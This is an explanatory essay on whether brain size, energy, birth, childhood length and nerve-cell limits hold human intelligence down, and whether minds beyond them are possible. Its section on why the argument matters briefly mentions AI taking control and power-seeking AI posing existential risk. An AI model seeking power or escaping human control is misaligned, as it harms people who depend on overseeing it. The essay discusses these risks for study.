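# Whether Human Intelligence Is Held Down by Biology, and Whether Technology Could Get Past Its Limits

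## The argument and its five premises

Human intelligence depends on the brain, which is limited in size, energy supply and speed. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body spends at rest, according to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). It also has to fit inside a skull, and a baby's skull has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Philosophers and AI researchers have used facts like these to argue that biological limits keep people from being more intelligent. They conclude that a mind without those limits, whether an altered brain or a machine, could be far more capable than any person.

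Most authors get through this reasoning in a paragraph. It has at least five separate steps, however, and the evidence for one step may have no bearing on the next:

1. The constraint premise: biological limits hold human intelligence where it is.
2. The contingency premise: those limits belong to human biology and its history, not to thinking as such.
3. The substrate premise: something other than living brain tissue can do intelligent thinking.
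4. The returns premise: easing the limits gives more ability, not just higher cost.
5. The attainability premise: people can in practice build or modify minds so as to ease the limits.

The conclusion is that minds much more capable than ours are possible, and that people could make them.

If the width of the pelvis limits the size of a newborn's head, and through it the size of the adult brain, that would support the constraint premise. It would also support the contingency premise, because the limit would come from human anatomy and not from the difficulty of tasks such as proving a theorem. But some limits don't depend on biology. For some problems, the number of steps that every known method takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that a larger brain would get only slightly further than a small one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind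 report, lists such results from complexity theory among the limits on any intelligent system, along with the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires. If limits like these explained the level of human intelligence, the contingency premise would be false.

The word "much" in the conclusion depends on the returns premise. If doubling the number of neurons improved reasoning by only one per cent, the other four premises could all be true and a mind much more capable than a person's might still be impossible. The attainability premise is needed because physics may allow a mind that nobody knows how to make.

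One version of the argument does not need the substrate premise. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) attributes to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn the view that something in the biological process may make non-biological intelligence impossible. It also gives Nick Bostrom's reply that a superintelligence might still come about through biological evolution or modification. Such a mind would still be limited by the slowness of living cells. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of runaway machine intelligence, Chalmers (2010) likewise expects speed and brain architecture to limit any enhancement that keeps a biological core. So if the substrate premise fails, the argument survives in a weaker form, and how much weaker depends on how far a biological brain can be enhanced.

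Even the constraint premise is not strictly necessary to the argument. Natural selection may have stopped where it did because extra intelligence brought too few extra surviving children, and smarter minds could still be possible. But the premise offers an explanation for why no animal is smarter than humans if greater intelligence is possible and useful. A narrow birth canal, for example, would explain this without implying that humans are as intelligent as any mind could be.

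### How authors have made the case

An endnote to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) contains an early version of the argument. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wondered why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He considered the possibility that any brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons would have insurmountable problems of organisation and become unbalanced, as a business can when it grows too large. But he thought other explanations were more acceptable. The neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, the head about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, and the body about as tall as the bones can bear. A top-heavy head is a problem only for creatures that have to carry one, but problems of organisation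 would affect a large mind made of any material, and so would count against the contingency premise.

Later authors have lengthened the list. Luke Muehlhauser, in a short popular chapter of 2011, *Plenty of Room Above Us*, calls the human level "not a natural plateau" and puts it down to such things as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. The fullest short list comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It names seven constraints on the brain and attaches rough figures to four of them:

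| Constraint | Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|
| Cell count | About 10¹¹ neurons, with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between them) |
| Energy | About 20 watts |
| Communication speed | Some hundreds of metres per second at most |
| Signalling frequency | Some hundreds of firings per second at most |
| Memory capacity | None |
| Component reliability | None |
| Input/output bandwidth | None |

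The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Muehlhauser puts the speed of nerve signals at 75 metres per second or less, several times below Carlsmith's ceiling, but the difference affects neither argument. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add less anatomical limits in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Many artificial networks share weights, using one set of learned connection strengths in many places at once, but a brain cannot. The brain also seems to get far too little experience for its size. If the best balance between computation and training data in AI systems carries over to brains, a human brain would need roughly 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. That is a big assumption, since brains and artificial networks learn by different rules.

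A list of limits does not show what lies beyond them, and the sources offer much less on this point. Good supposed in 1962 that once a machine had the latent intelligence of a human baby, a small percentage increase in cost would bring it to the level of the baby Newton. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it fairly probable that a machine far surpassing the cleverest person would cost twice as much as one of ordinary human attainments. He gave no calculation for either guess. Muehlhauser observes that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny beside the gap between the idiot and a mouse. That makes the differences among people look small, but it only compares Einstein with lesser minds, so it leaves open how much room there is above him.

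Carlsmith notes that abilities differ among people and across species, and that machines already match or beat people at calculation, some games and image recognition. He therefore finds it very likely that possible systems free of some or all of the constraints could learn and reason much better than humans can. These machines show that the human level is not a limit in those tasks, but they are weaker evidence about general ability, because a calculator's advantage comes from being built for one thing.

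Chalmers argues, without appealing to anatomy, that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached or come close to an upper limit on intelligence. Modern humans appeared very recently in a very long process, and nothing connects when they appeared with where such a limit lies. An opponent can answer that humans are in fact at a limit, or at least at a local peak with no easy path to higher intelligence. Chalmers accepts that this is possible but sees little reason to expect it in advance. His argument counts against a limit exactly at the human level, but it is much weaker against diminishing returns, which he himself calls perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway growth in intelligence.

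Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but commit to less than Muehlhauser does. They think it unlikely that artificial intelligence would plateau at or near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". This could be true even if individual systems did plateau there, because a million copies of a system no more intelligent than one person might outperform any human group.

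### Three senses of "contingent"

To call something contingent is to say that it could have been otherwise. Applied to human intelligence, the word can carry any of three claims:

- Contingent in origin: evolution might not have produced human intelligence at all.
- Contingent in its limits: the limits on human intelligence depend on conditions that people or events can change.
- Contingent in rank: human intelligence is not the highest level possible.

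Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose Ruth learned noughts and crosses only because rain cancelled a school trip, and she now plays it perfectly. Her skill is contingent in origin, but nobody can play better than she does and no condition that anyone could change is holding her back. Suppose instead that every child at her school learns to play the game perfectly, and that a club rule allows five seconds a move. Ruth no longer learned the game by accident. The limit on her thinking time is contingent, because the club could drop the rule, but she would play no better without it. Finally, rank alone holds if every child at the school learns chess and Ruth has reached a standard that no coaching or extra time will raise, but stronger players exist.

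The argument needs the returns premise to get from the contingency premise, which is about limits, to the conclusion, which is about rank. As the five-second rule shows, lifting a limit does not always bring a benefit. The argument does not assume that human intelligence arose by chance, although phrases such as Muehlhauser's "accidental" marker suggest that it does. A chance origin may even count against the attainability premise. Chalmers argues that since blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, people working with foresight should be able to do so much faster, but he lists as one possible objection that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. The more luck it needed, the less the existence of human intelligence shows about how hard such intelligence is to make.

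### Intelligence, human level and superintelligence

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Some critics deny that minds can be ranked by such a bundle of abilities. Carlsmith replies that many separate things make a house good to live in, and a mansion can still be better than a shack. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so whether a machine is conscious or "really" understands does not affect the result. He also shows how to avoid the word "intelligence" by asking whether systems could have more of a particular capacity, such as programming, than people do, and which other capacities would rise with it.

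Genewein and colleagues use a formal measure as their reference point, the Legg-Hutter score, named after two of the report's authors. It is the average reward an agent would earn across every task that a computer could in principle specify, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can compute the score, but it gives meaning to the idea of a scale of intelligence that extends beyond the human range.

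Human level means about the performance of a typical adult on most mental tasks, and superintelligence means a system far more capable than people across nearly all mental tasks. A program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else is therefore not superintelligent. Definitions of superintelligence differ widely in how much capability they require. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and leaves open whether it runs on computers or on cultured brain tissue. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

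The human standard is fixed at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so the standard would otherwise rise as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. Tools also complicate the constraint premise, since writing already eases the limits of memory and a research institute can hold more knowledge than one person. Carlsmith accepts that the most important human actors have been groups with technology, and adds that a single person, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He still holds that groups depend centrally on their members' brains.

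Groups are also poor at some things. Bostrom refuses to call the scientific community a superintelligence because one cannot hold a real-time conversation with it, and Good remarked in 1962 that committees have to communicate by speech, which is slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the world", in which four strong players suggested moves while tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won, so adding people had not produced a better chess player than him. It therefore matters whether a claim about machines surpassing "us" refers to a typical adult, an expert, or an institution with its libraries and computers.

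### Why the argument matters, and what it leaves open

People who worry about losing control of advanced AI usually assume that systems much more capable than humans can exist. This assumption is old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas that quotes Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

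Carlsmith describes creating agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire", and he applies the warning to new biological agents as well as to machines. A common argument for the warning is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, supposedly because humans are cleverer. He finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the systems they build. In 2021 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it above 10%. The possibility of greater-than-human minds is only background to that estimate, which depends on six further premises, including ones about incentives, control and deployment.

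The argument gives no dates. Good guessed in 1962 that the decisive machine would arrive in 1978. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Either forecast is compatible with all five premises. The premises also don't settle what a more capable mind would want. Chalmers treats the values of such systems as a separate design problem, and expects it to look quite different for an enhanced human, who starts with human values, than for a machine built from scratch.

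Whether self-improvement would be explosive is a further question. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design a still better machine, which would do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would become self-reinforcing in this way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that an explosion might also level off well below the limits of intelligence. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, these gains total about 21%. In that case, a designer who wanted a much more capable mind would need some method other than having each generation build the next, and the five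 premises do not specify one.

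## What limits the size of the human brain

Most arguments that biology holds down human intelligence concern brain size. A larger brain would need more room at birth, more food and a longer childhood, and any of these may have kept human brains from evolving to be larger. Whether they also kept people from becoming more intelligent depends on how much ability the extra tissue would have added.

### Birth

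In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the problem of human birth the obstetrical dilemma. Human ancestors walked upright at least 4 million years ago, but their brains began to grow only about 2 million years ago, so large-headed babies had to pass through a pelvis that had already adapted to walking. Washburn thought that a wider pelvis would make birth easier but walking harder. In his view, human babies are therefore born early, while their heads are still small, and do most of their brain growth afterwards. The fit is still tight, and *Humans as inverted bats* (Grunstra, Zachos and colleagues, 2019) puts the worldwide rate of obstructed labour, in which the baby cannot move down the birth canal despite strong contractions, at 3 to 6%.

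A human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023, *Take it to the limit*). The human brain therefore grows to about 3.6 times its newborn size, while other primates' brains grow to about 2.3 times theirs. So the pelvis limits the size of the newborn's head but affects the size of the adult brain only indirectly. A newborn with the same size head could still develop a larger adult brain if its brain grew faster or for longer after birth.

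Babies could in principle also be born even earlier, but this would probably do harm. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, describe a Danish study with IQ scores for 227,403 men aged 18. The more premature a man's birth, the lower his score tended to be, even after the researchers allowed for malformations and family background. However, premature babies are not adapted to early birth, so the study is only a rough guide to how a species that always gave birth earlier would fare.

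Researchers disagree about whether walking needs a narrow pelvis. Anna Warrener and colleagues measured how much energy a small group of American students used when walking and running, and found no link with hip width. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, object that the students were recreational runners, so the sample probably left out people whose hips were badly suited to running. They also cite a reanalysis of the same data in which energy use rose slightly with hip width among the women. But *Testing the limits* (2026) simulated walking with hip widths outside the normal human range and found that the muscles could redistribute the load, so walking took little extra energy.

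A wide birth canal seems to have other disadvantages. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* (2026) reports that in UK Biobank, a British medical database, wider canals were associated with slower walking and more osteoarthritis of the hip, and narrower ones with more obstructed labour and emergency caesareans. Narrower canals were also associated with fewer disorders of the pelvic floor, the muscles that hold up the abdominal organs when a person stands. Upright posture may therefore keep the canal narrow more through wear on joints and muscles than through the energy needed for walking. The contingency premise holds for this limit under either explanation.

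In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that birth comes early because labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can keep providing. They put her limit at about 2.1 times her basal metabolic rate, the energy she uses at complete rest when not pregnant. If they were right, a wider pelvis alone would not lead to newborns with larger brains.

Their limit came from a single study of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues pooled 12 studies, covering 303 women in eight countries. In a third of the studies, the average woman went over the supposed limit, and on average energy use kept rising through pregnancy instead of levelling off. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kg at 40 weeks, far above a normal birth weight, for its needs to reach the limit. If the limit is 2.5 times the basal rate, as data from endurance athletes suggest, the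 fetus would have to weigh 6.9 kg.

The pooled studies used different methods, and one included only six women. Webb and Haeusler also co-wrote *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, so they are not neutral. Burkart and colleagues still count the mother's metabolism among the reasons birth cannot come later. But the calculated weights make it hard to believe that her energy supply alone sets the date of birth.

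### Birth in other primates

The idea that human birth is uniquely difficult owes much to a diagram based on measurements that the primatologist Adolph Schultz made in the 1940s. The diagram shows a human baby's head filling the opening of the mother's pelvis, while the heads of other newborn apes have room to spare. Schultz measured every species at the points that matter in human birth, but in other primates the pelvis is narrowest lower down, and babies often come out face first.

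Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, repeated the comparison with measurements suited to each species. They used three-dimensional pelvic scans of 130 adult females from 29 species, and head measurements from 40 newborns. They fitted the largest possible ellipse into each species' pelvic inlet, the ring of bone at the top of the birth canal, and divided the area of the newborn's head by the area of the ellipse. A ratio above 1 means the head is larger than the opening.

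Humans have the tightest fit at birth of any living ape, with the newborn's head nearly filling the mother's pelvic inlet. But the ratio of head size to inlet size is above 1 in most monkeys of the Americas, including cotton-top tamarins (1.87) and squirrel monkeys (1.92). Small primates tend to have tight fits because they have relatively large babies and relatively small inlets. Humans have a tight fit despite their large bodies, because the newborn's head is large and the inlet is small for an ape of human size.

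A newborn's head can pass through a pelvic opening smaller than itself because the opening can stretch. In squirrel monkeys, the pelvic ligaments relax during labour and the area of the inlet doubles. The ratio of head size to opening size therefore doesn't directly measure how dangerous birth is. Japanese macaques also have a rather tight fit, but researchers who monitored 281 of them over 27 years recorded no deaths of mothers or newborns that they could link to birth. The exact ratios are uncertain because the sample averages only four or five pelvises and one or two newborns per species, but the gap between humans and squirrel monkeys is probably too large to be due to sampling error.

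These results weaken the popular claim that the birth canal caps human intelligence. Squirrel monkeys can be born with heads much larger than the bony opening, although many infants may die as a result. In one captive colony, 16% of infants were stillborn and 34% died within 100 days. Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger evidence against the claim. They have roomy pelvises and brains about a third the size of ours, so something other than birth must keep their brains small, and it may also limit ours. But an earlier study, which measured lower in the canal, found that the fit in chimpanzees was about as tight as in humans. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues think that study underestimated the room there, because the base of the spine may tilt out of the way during labour.

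The birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head, because without surgery more mothers and babies would die in childbirth if heads were larger. But nobody has shown that adults would be more intelligent if the birth canal were wider.

### Energy

The human brain uses a fifth or slightly more of the body's energy, compared with 8 to 10% in other primates and 3 to 5% in most other mammals, according to *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022). Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain uses more than half of the body's resting energy at birth and about two thirds at around the age of four, when the rest of the body grows slowly. Food shortages at these ages are dangerous because a growing brain, unlike some other organs, cannot go without energy for a while and catch up later.

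*The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995), by Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler, gives the best-known account of how humans came to be able to fuel such a large brain. People use about as much energy at rest as expected for a mammal of their size, although their brains use far more than expected, so some other organ must use less. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that it was the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is only about 60% of the expected size in humans. A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, so on this view meat, and perhaps later cooking, made the larger brain possible.

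In 2011, Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found that those with large brains for their size did not tend to have smaller guts, or to have smaller versions of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees do, after allowing for body size. It seems that humans did not have to get all the energy for their brains by using less elsewhere in the body. The hypothesis no longer has much support as a general rule, but the gut may still have shrunk to free energy for the brain in the human line, since a comparison across living mammals cannot rule out a trade-off in one lineage.

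In *Metabolic Constraint Imposes Tradeoff Between Body Size and Number of Brain Neurons in Human Evolution* (2012), Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated how long primates would have to feed each day to support their brains and bodies. They assumed that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or about 516 for the human brain's 86 billion. They added the energy used by the rest of the body, and divided the total by the energy that wild primates get from an hour of feeding on raw food. A primate that fed for eight hours a day could support 53 billion neurons only if it weighed no more than about 25 kg. An animal with a human brain and body would have to feed for more than nine hours a day. They concluded that great apes had put their energy into large bodies instead of more neurons, and that cooking probably freed human ancestors from this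 tradeoff.

The result is sensitive to how much food an animal finds in an hour. In a similar 2016 model, Alianda Cornélio and colleagues found that foraging efficiency affected the number of neurons much more than body mass did. They also found that brain size rose steadily in the fossil record, with no connection to the evidence for control of fire, and that mice got no more energy from cooked meat than from raw. The mouse result is weak evidence about plant foods such as tubers. But if better foraging could also have supplied the energy for a larger brain, cooking was not necessary.

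Whichever account is right, neurons still need fuel, but the supply grew through better food, better tools or more sharing. This limit fits the contingency premise because it depends on conditions that people can change and have already changed a good deal.

### A long childhood

Larger brains take longer to mature. Primate species with larger brains have longer pregnancies, wean later, start breeding later and leave longer gaps between births. They also live longer, but not enough to make up for the lost births. The maximum rate of population growth therefore falls as brain size rises, and at some point deaths outnumber births even in good conditions. Burkart and colleagues call this point the "gray ceiling".

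The estimated upper limit on brain size is about 665 cubic centimetres for a primate whose mothers raise their young without help. Female brains average 326 cubic centimetres in bonobos, 434 in gorillas and 1,213 in humans. By this estimate, an ape species with human-sized brains would die out if mothers raised their young alone. Burkart and colleagues argue that human ancestors exceeded this limit because fathers, grandmothers and others fed and carried the children, which let mothers wean early and have another baby long before the previous one was independent.

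On this account, a better diet was not enough. Good food such as meat is hard to get, and a mother with a helpless infant could hardly have hunted or gathered enough for both of them. Extra calories also would not have solved the problem of slow breeding. Fossil teeth suggest that early weaning came before the large brains of modern humans, which fits this account.

The figure of 665 is best treated as rough, because it comes from a trend across living primates and because van Schaik, who helped devise the ceiling, is also among those who use it to argue for shared care. The ceiling limits how many children large-brained parents can raise, which depends on how they live as well as on their anatomy.

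### What a larger brain buys

People with larger brains do only slightly better on intelligence tests, which suggests that size does not matter a great deal. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people whose brains had been scanned. They found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ scores, so differences in volume account for about 6% of the variance in scores. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 points higher on average.

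Estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence have tended to fall. The first brain-scan study, in 1991, found 0.51, and Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued in 2017 for 0.40 with good intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues agree that better tests give higher values. But when they analysed the data in every way they thought reasonable, the results ran from 0.10 to 0.37, with most near 0.24. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish high values than low ones. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* describes a study of 13,608 adults that found 0.19.

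These correlations do not show that larger brains cause higher scores, because other factors, such as good health in childhood, could increase both brain size and scores. They also cannot show what would happen to someone with a brain twice the normal size, since nobody in the samples had one.

Comparisons between species show more clearly why volume is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is about a thousand times heavier than a mouse's, but cows are not obviously cleverer than mice, partly because large brains can have surprisingly few neurons for their weight. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated the number of neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid, and Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used the same method on birds in 2016. The last column of the table shows the number of neurons divided by brain weight.

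| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 170 million |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 150 million |
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 21 million |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 73 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 57 million |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 56 million |

Rodent species with larger brains have larger, less densely packed neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times heavier. A rodent with as many neurons as a human, 86 billion, would need a brain of about 35 kg. Hoofed mammals also have loosely packed neurons. Counts in related species suggest that a cow has a few billion neurons, perhaps 40 or 50 times as many as a mouse,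 though its brain is a thousand times heavier.

Even so, a cow should have a large advantage over a mouse if only the number of neurons mattered, so where the neurons are and what they do must matter too. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the reasoning and planning, has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in humans. Some of a cow's extra neurons presumably serve its much larger body. A fair test for both a cow and a mouse is also hard to design, so nobody can say exactly how their abilities compare.

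Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have 28 billion, and gorillas, which have 33 billion. Luppi and colleagues note that the human total is about what one would expect of a primate brain of that size. Our brains are therefore larger than those of other apes but not more densely packed. However, the regions that combine information from several senses have grown more than the general primate trend predicts. This makes it hard to credit human intelligence to neuron number alone, or to say how much another 10 billion neurons would add. Ravens pack neurons more than twice as densely as humans do, so living tissue allows denser packing than ours.

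### Limits that food and surgery have loosened

Some of these limits are now much weaker for people in rich countries. Most people there have more than enough food to fuel a larger brain. Caesarean sections deliver babies that could not have passed through the birth canal, and Grunstra, Betti and colleagues say that modern obstetrics has relaxed natural selection for a wide birth canal. Good nutrition also makes women taller, and taller mothers on average have larger birth canals and can deliver larger babies, according to *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm*.

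Human brains may have grown a little in recent generations. Charles DeCarli and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among participants in a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts, people born in the 1970s had about 6.6% more space inside the skull than people born in the 1930s. Better childhood health and nutrition are a likely cause. The gain resembles the rise in average height over the same period, and there is no reason to expect it to continue once children are well fed.

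More food and safer births would not be enough to make human brains larger. Genes and development usually stop a child's brain growing long before food runs out, and a well-fed child puts the spare calories into height or fat. Caesareans allow babies with larger heads to survive, but adult brains would become larger over the generations only if people who inherited a tendency to larger brains also had more surviving children. Safe caesareans have existed for only a few generations, which is very little time for such a change even if selection favoured it. Neither food nor surgery would solve the problems of wiring, signal delay and heat that a larger brain would bring.

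## What limits the speed and wiring of nerve cells

A larger brain has to send signals farther, and nerve cells send them slowly. Faster cells need more space and energy, and smaller ones are less reliable. These limits come from the cells themselves, so they are more likely than the birth canal to be a lasting limit on brains made of neurons.

### How a nerve cell sends a signal

A neuron collects signals from other cells and sends its own along a thin fibre called an axon. At rest, the inside of the axon is negatively charged compared with the outside. Its membrane contains ion channels, which are proteins that open to let ions (charged atoms) through. If the voltage at one point rises far enough, sodium channels open and sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Some of this current flows ahead inside the axon and opens the channels in the next stretch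 of membrane, so a pulse of voltage, called a spike, moves along the axon. Potassium channels then open behind it and bring the voltage back down. When the spike reaches the end of the axon, it usually makes the cell release chemicals that affect the next neuron.

A spike moves far more slowly than a signal in a copper wire because each stretch of bare membrane has to regenerate it. In thin, bare axons it travels at roughly a metre per second or less. Many long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with gaps, and regenerate the spike only at the gaps. This raises the speed to tens of metres per second, and to about a hundred in the thickest nerves. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites an estimate by Samuel Wang and colleagues that the fastest axons take 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross the cortex. At one metre per second, a signal would take about 150 milliseconds to travel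 the roughly 15 cm from one end of a human brain to the other.

Neurons can fire at most some hundreds of times a second, the limit in Carlsmith's list, because their ion channels need a moment to recover after each spike. Cells in the cortex typically average only a few spikes a second, probably in large part because of energy. Every spike lets ions across the membrane, and the cell then has to use energy to pump them back. Communication takes 80% of the energy that the human cortex uses, according to Scientific American's 2011 article *The Limits of Intelligence*. Wang and colleagues estimated that the energy supply could support an average of about 7 spikes a second, give or take 2, across all the axons of the cortex, which is far below the top rate.

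### Why axons cannot be much thinner

Thinner axons would save space and energy and let neurons sit closer together. But ion channels are so small that the random jostling of molecules sometimes opens them. In a thick axon this does no harm, because the current from one channel drains away along the inside of the axon. A thin axon has a much higher internal resistance, so less of the current drains away. If the channel stays open long enough, it can charge the surrounding membrane enough to start a spike, even though no other neuron has sent a signal.

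Recording from such thin fibres is difficult, so Faisal and Laughlin (2002) simulated them in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*. In axons thinner than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), a single channel could set off a spike, and accidental spikes occurred more than five times a second. Doubling or halving the number of channels per unit area of membrane made little difference.

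In 2005 Faisal and Laughlin, with John White, worked out how thin an axon can be before it starts to produce accidental spikes. *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives their critical diameters as 150 nanometres for a mammal's cortical axon and 200 for a squid's. Another BioNumbers entry gives the threshold they used as only 0.02 accidental spikes a second, or one every 50 seconds. The rate rises exponentially as axons get thinner, and below 80 to 100 nanometres it disrupts communication altogether. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons of 150 to 200 nanometres were "impossibly noisy", which is stronger than his papers support. Many axons in the cerebellum evidently work at about 200 nanometres across.

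Thinner axons, however, lose information well before they become useless. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007), a simulated axon 200 nanometres across fired by accident about once a second. Fewer than 1% of real spikes failed to arrive, but their timing became less exact as they travelled. Each spike lost about a quarter of its information over two millimetres, falling from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Axons more than 500 nanometres across were reliable.

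Real axons can adjust in ways a simulation may miss. Brunner, Arszovszki and colleagues (2024), in *Axons compensate for biophysical constraints of variable size*, recorded from small axons in slices of rat brain and found that spikes kept the same shape even where an axon's thickness varied tenfold. The thinner parts had more potassium channels of a kind that helps end the spike. This is a reason not to treat the simulated diameters as exact, but the recordings measured the shape of spikes, not how often they start by accident. The thinnest known axons are also about 100 nanometres across, close to the simulated limit.

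Neuron cell bodies have a similar problem. In the simulations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired by accident more than ten times a second. They also seemed too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power their spikes.

A channel less prone to switching at random would help. Laughlin compares the channel to a switch with a spring. A stiffer spring would stop random jostling from flipping the switch, but the neuron would then have to use more energy to flip it.

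Noise also limits how well any channel can detect a voltage. The voltage comes from ions near the membrane, which move about at random, so a channel has to average over them for a while to get a clear reading. Betancourt and Machta (2026), in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, calculated that detecting a change of 10 millivolts takes between 0.1 and 10 microseconds, depending on the size of the sensor. Real channels respond to such a change in about 100 microseconds, and in the fastest axons they must do so in about 10. There seems to be room for perhaps a tenfold improvement at most. The calculation assumes a particular way of sensing charge, and Betancourt and Machta accept that they cannot rule out a less noisy one.

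### What it costs to wire a larger brain

If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, every distance inside it grows by a factor of about 1.26, the cube root of 2. If the axons get longer but no thicker, signals take 26% longer to arrive. To keep the delays the same, signals have to travel 26% faster, and the usual way to speed them up is to thicken the axons.

In a bare axon, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so an axon that must conduct 1.26 times faster has to be 1.26², or about 1.59, times thicker. Volume is length times cross-sectional area, and the area grows with the square of the diameter. If the axon is also 1.26 times longer, it takes up 1.26 × 1.59², or about 3.2, times as much space. In a myelinated axon, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so the axon only has to be 1.26 times thicker, and its volume grows by a factor of 1.26 × 1.26², or about 2.

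| When brain volume doubles and delays stay the same | Bare axon | Myelinated axon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | × 1.26 | × 1.26 |
| Thickness | × 1.59 | × 1.26 |
| Volume of each axon | × 3.2 | × 2 |
| Volume of all axons, if their number also doubles | × 6.3 | × 4 |

In a brain twice the size, the same number of myelinated axons takes up twice the space, which leaves no room for more of them. But the reason for enlarging a brain would presumably be to add neurons. With twice as many neurons, each with its own axon, the myelinated wiring needs four times the space.

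In humans, white matter, which consists mostly of myelinated axons, makes up about 35% of the brain. If the present brain has a volume of 100, white matter takes up 35 and everything else 65. In the doubled brain, white matter would take up 140 out of 200. That would leave only 60 for everything else, less than before, even though this space would have to hold twice as many neurons. The brain would have to grow further to make room, which would lengthen the distances again.

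The example also assumes that each neuron keeps the same number of connections. Linking every unit directly to every other would require far more. Hofman calculates that U units would need U(U − 1) connections, so 10 units need 90 and 20 units need 380. Brains avoid this by connecting sparsely. He estimates that each small processing module in the human cortex has links to about a thousand others, and that a signal can get from one module to any other in about two steps.

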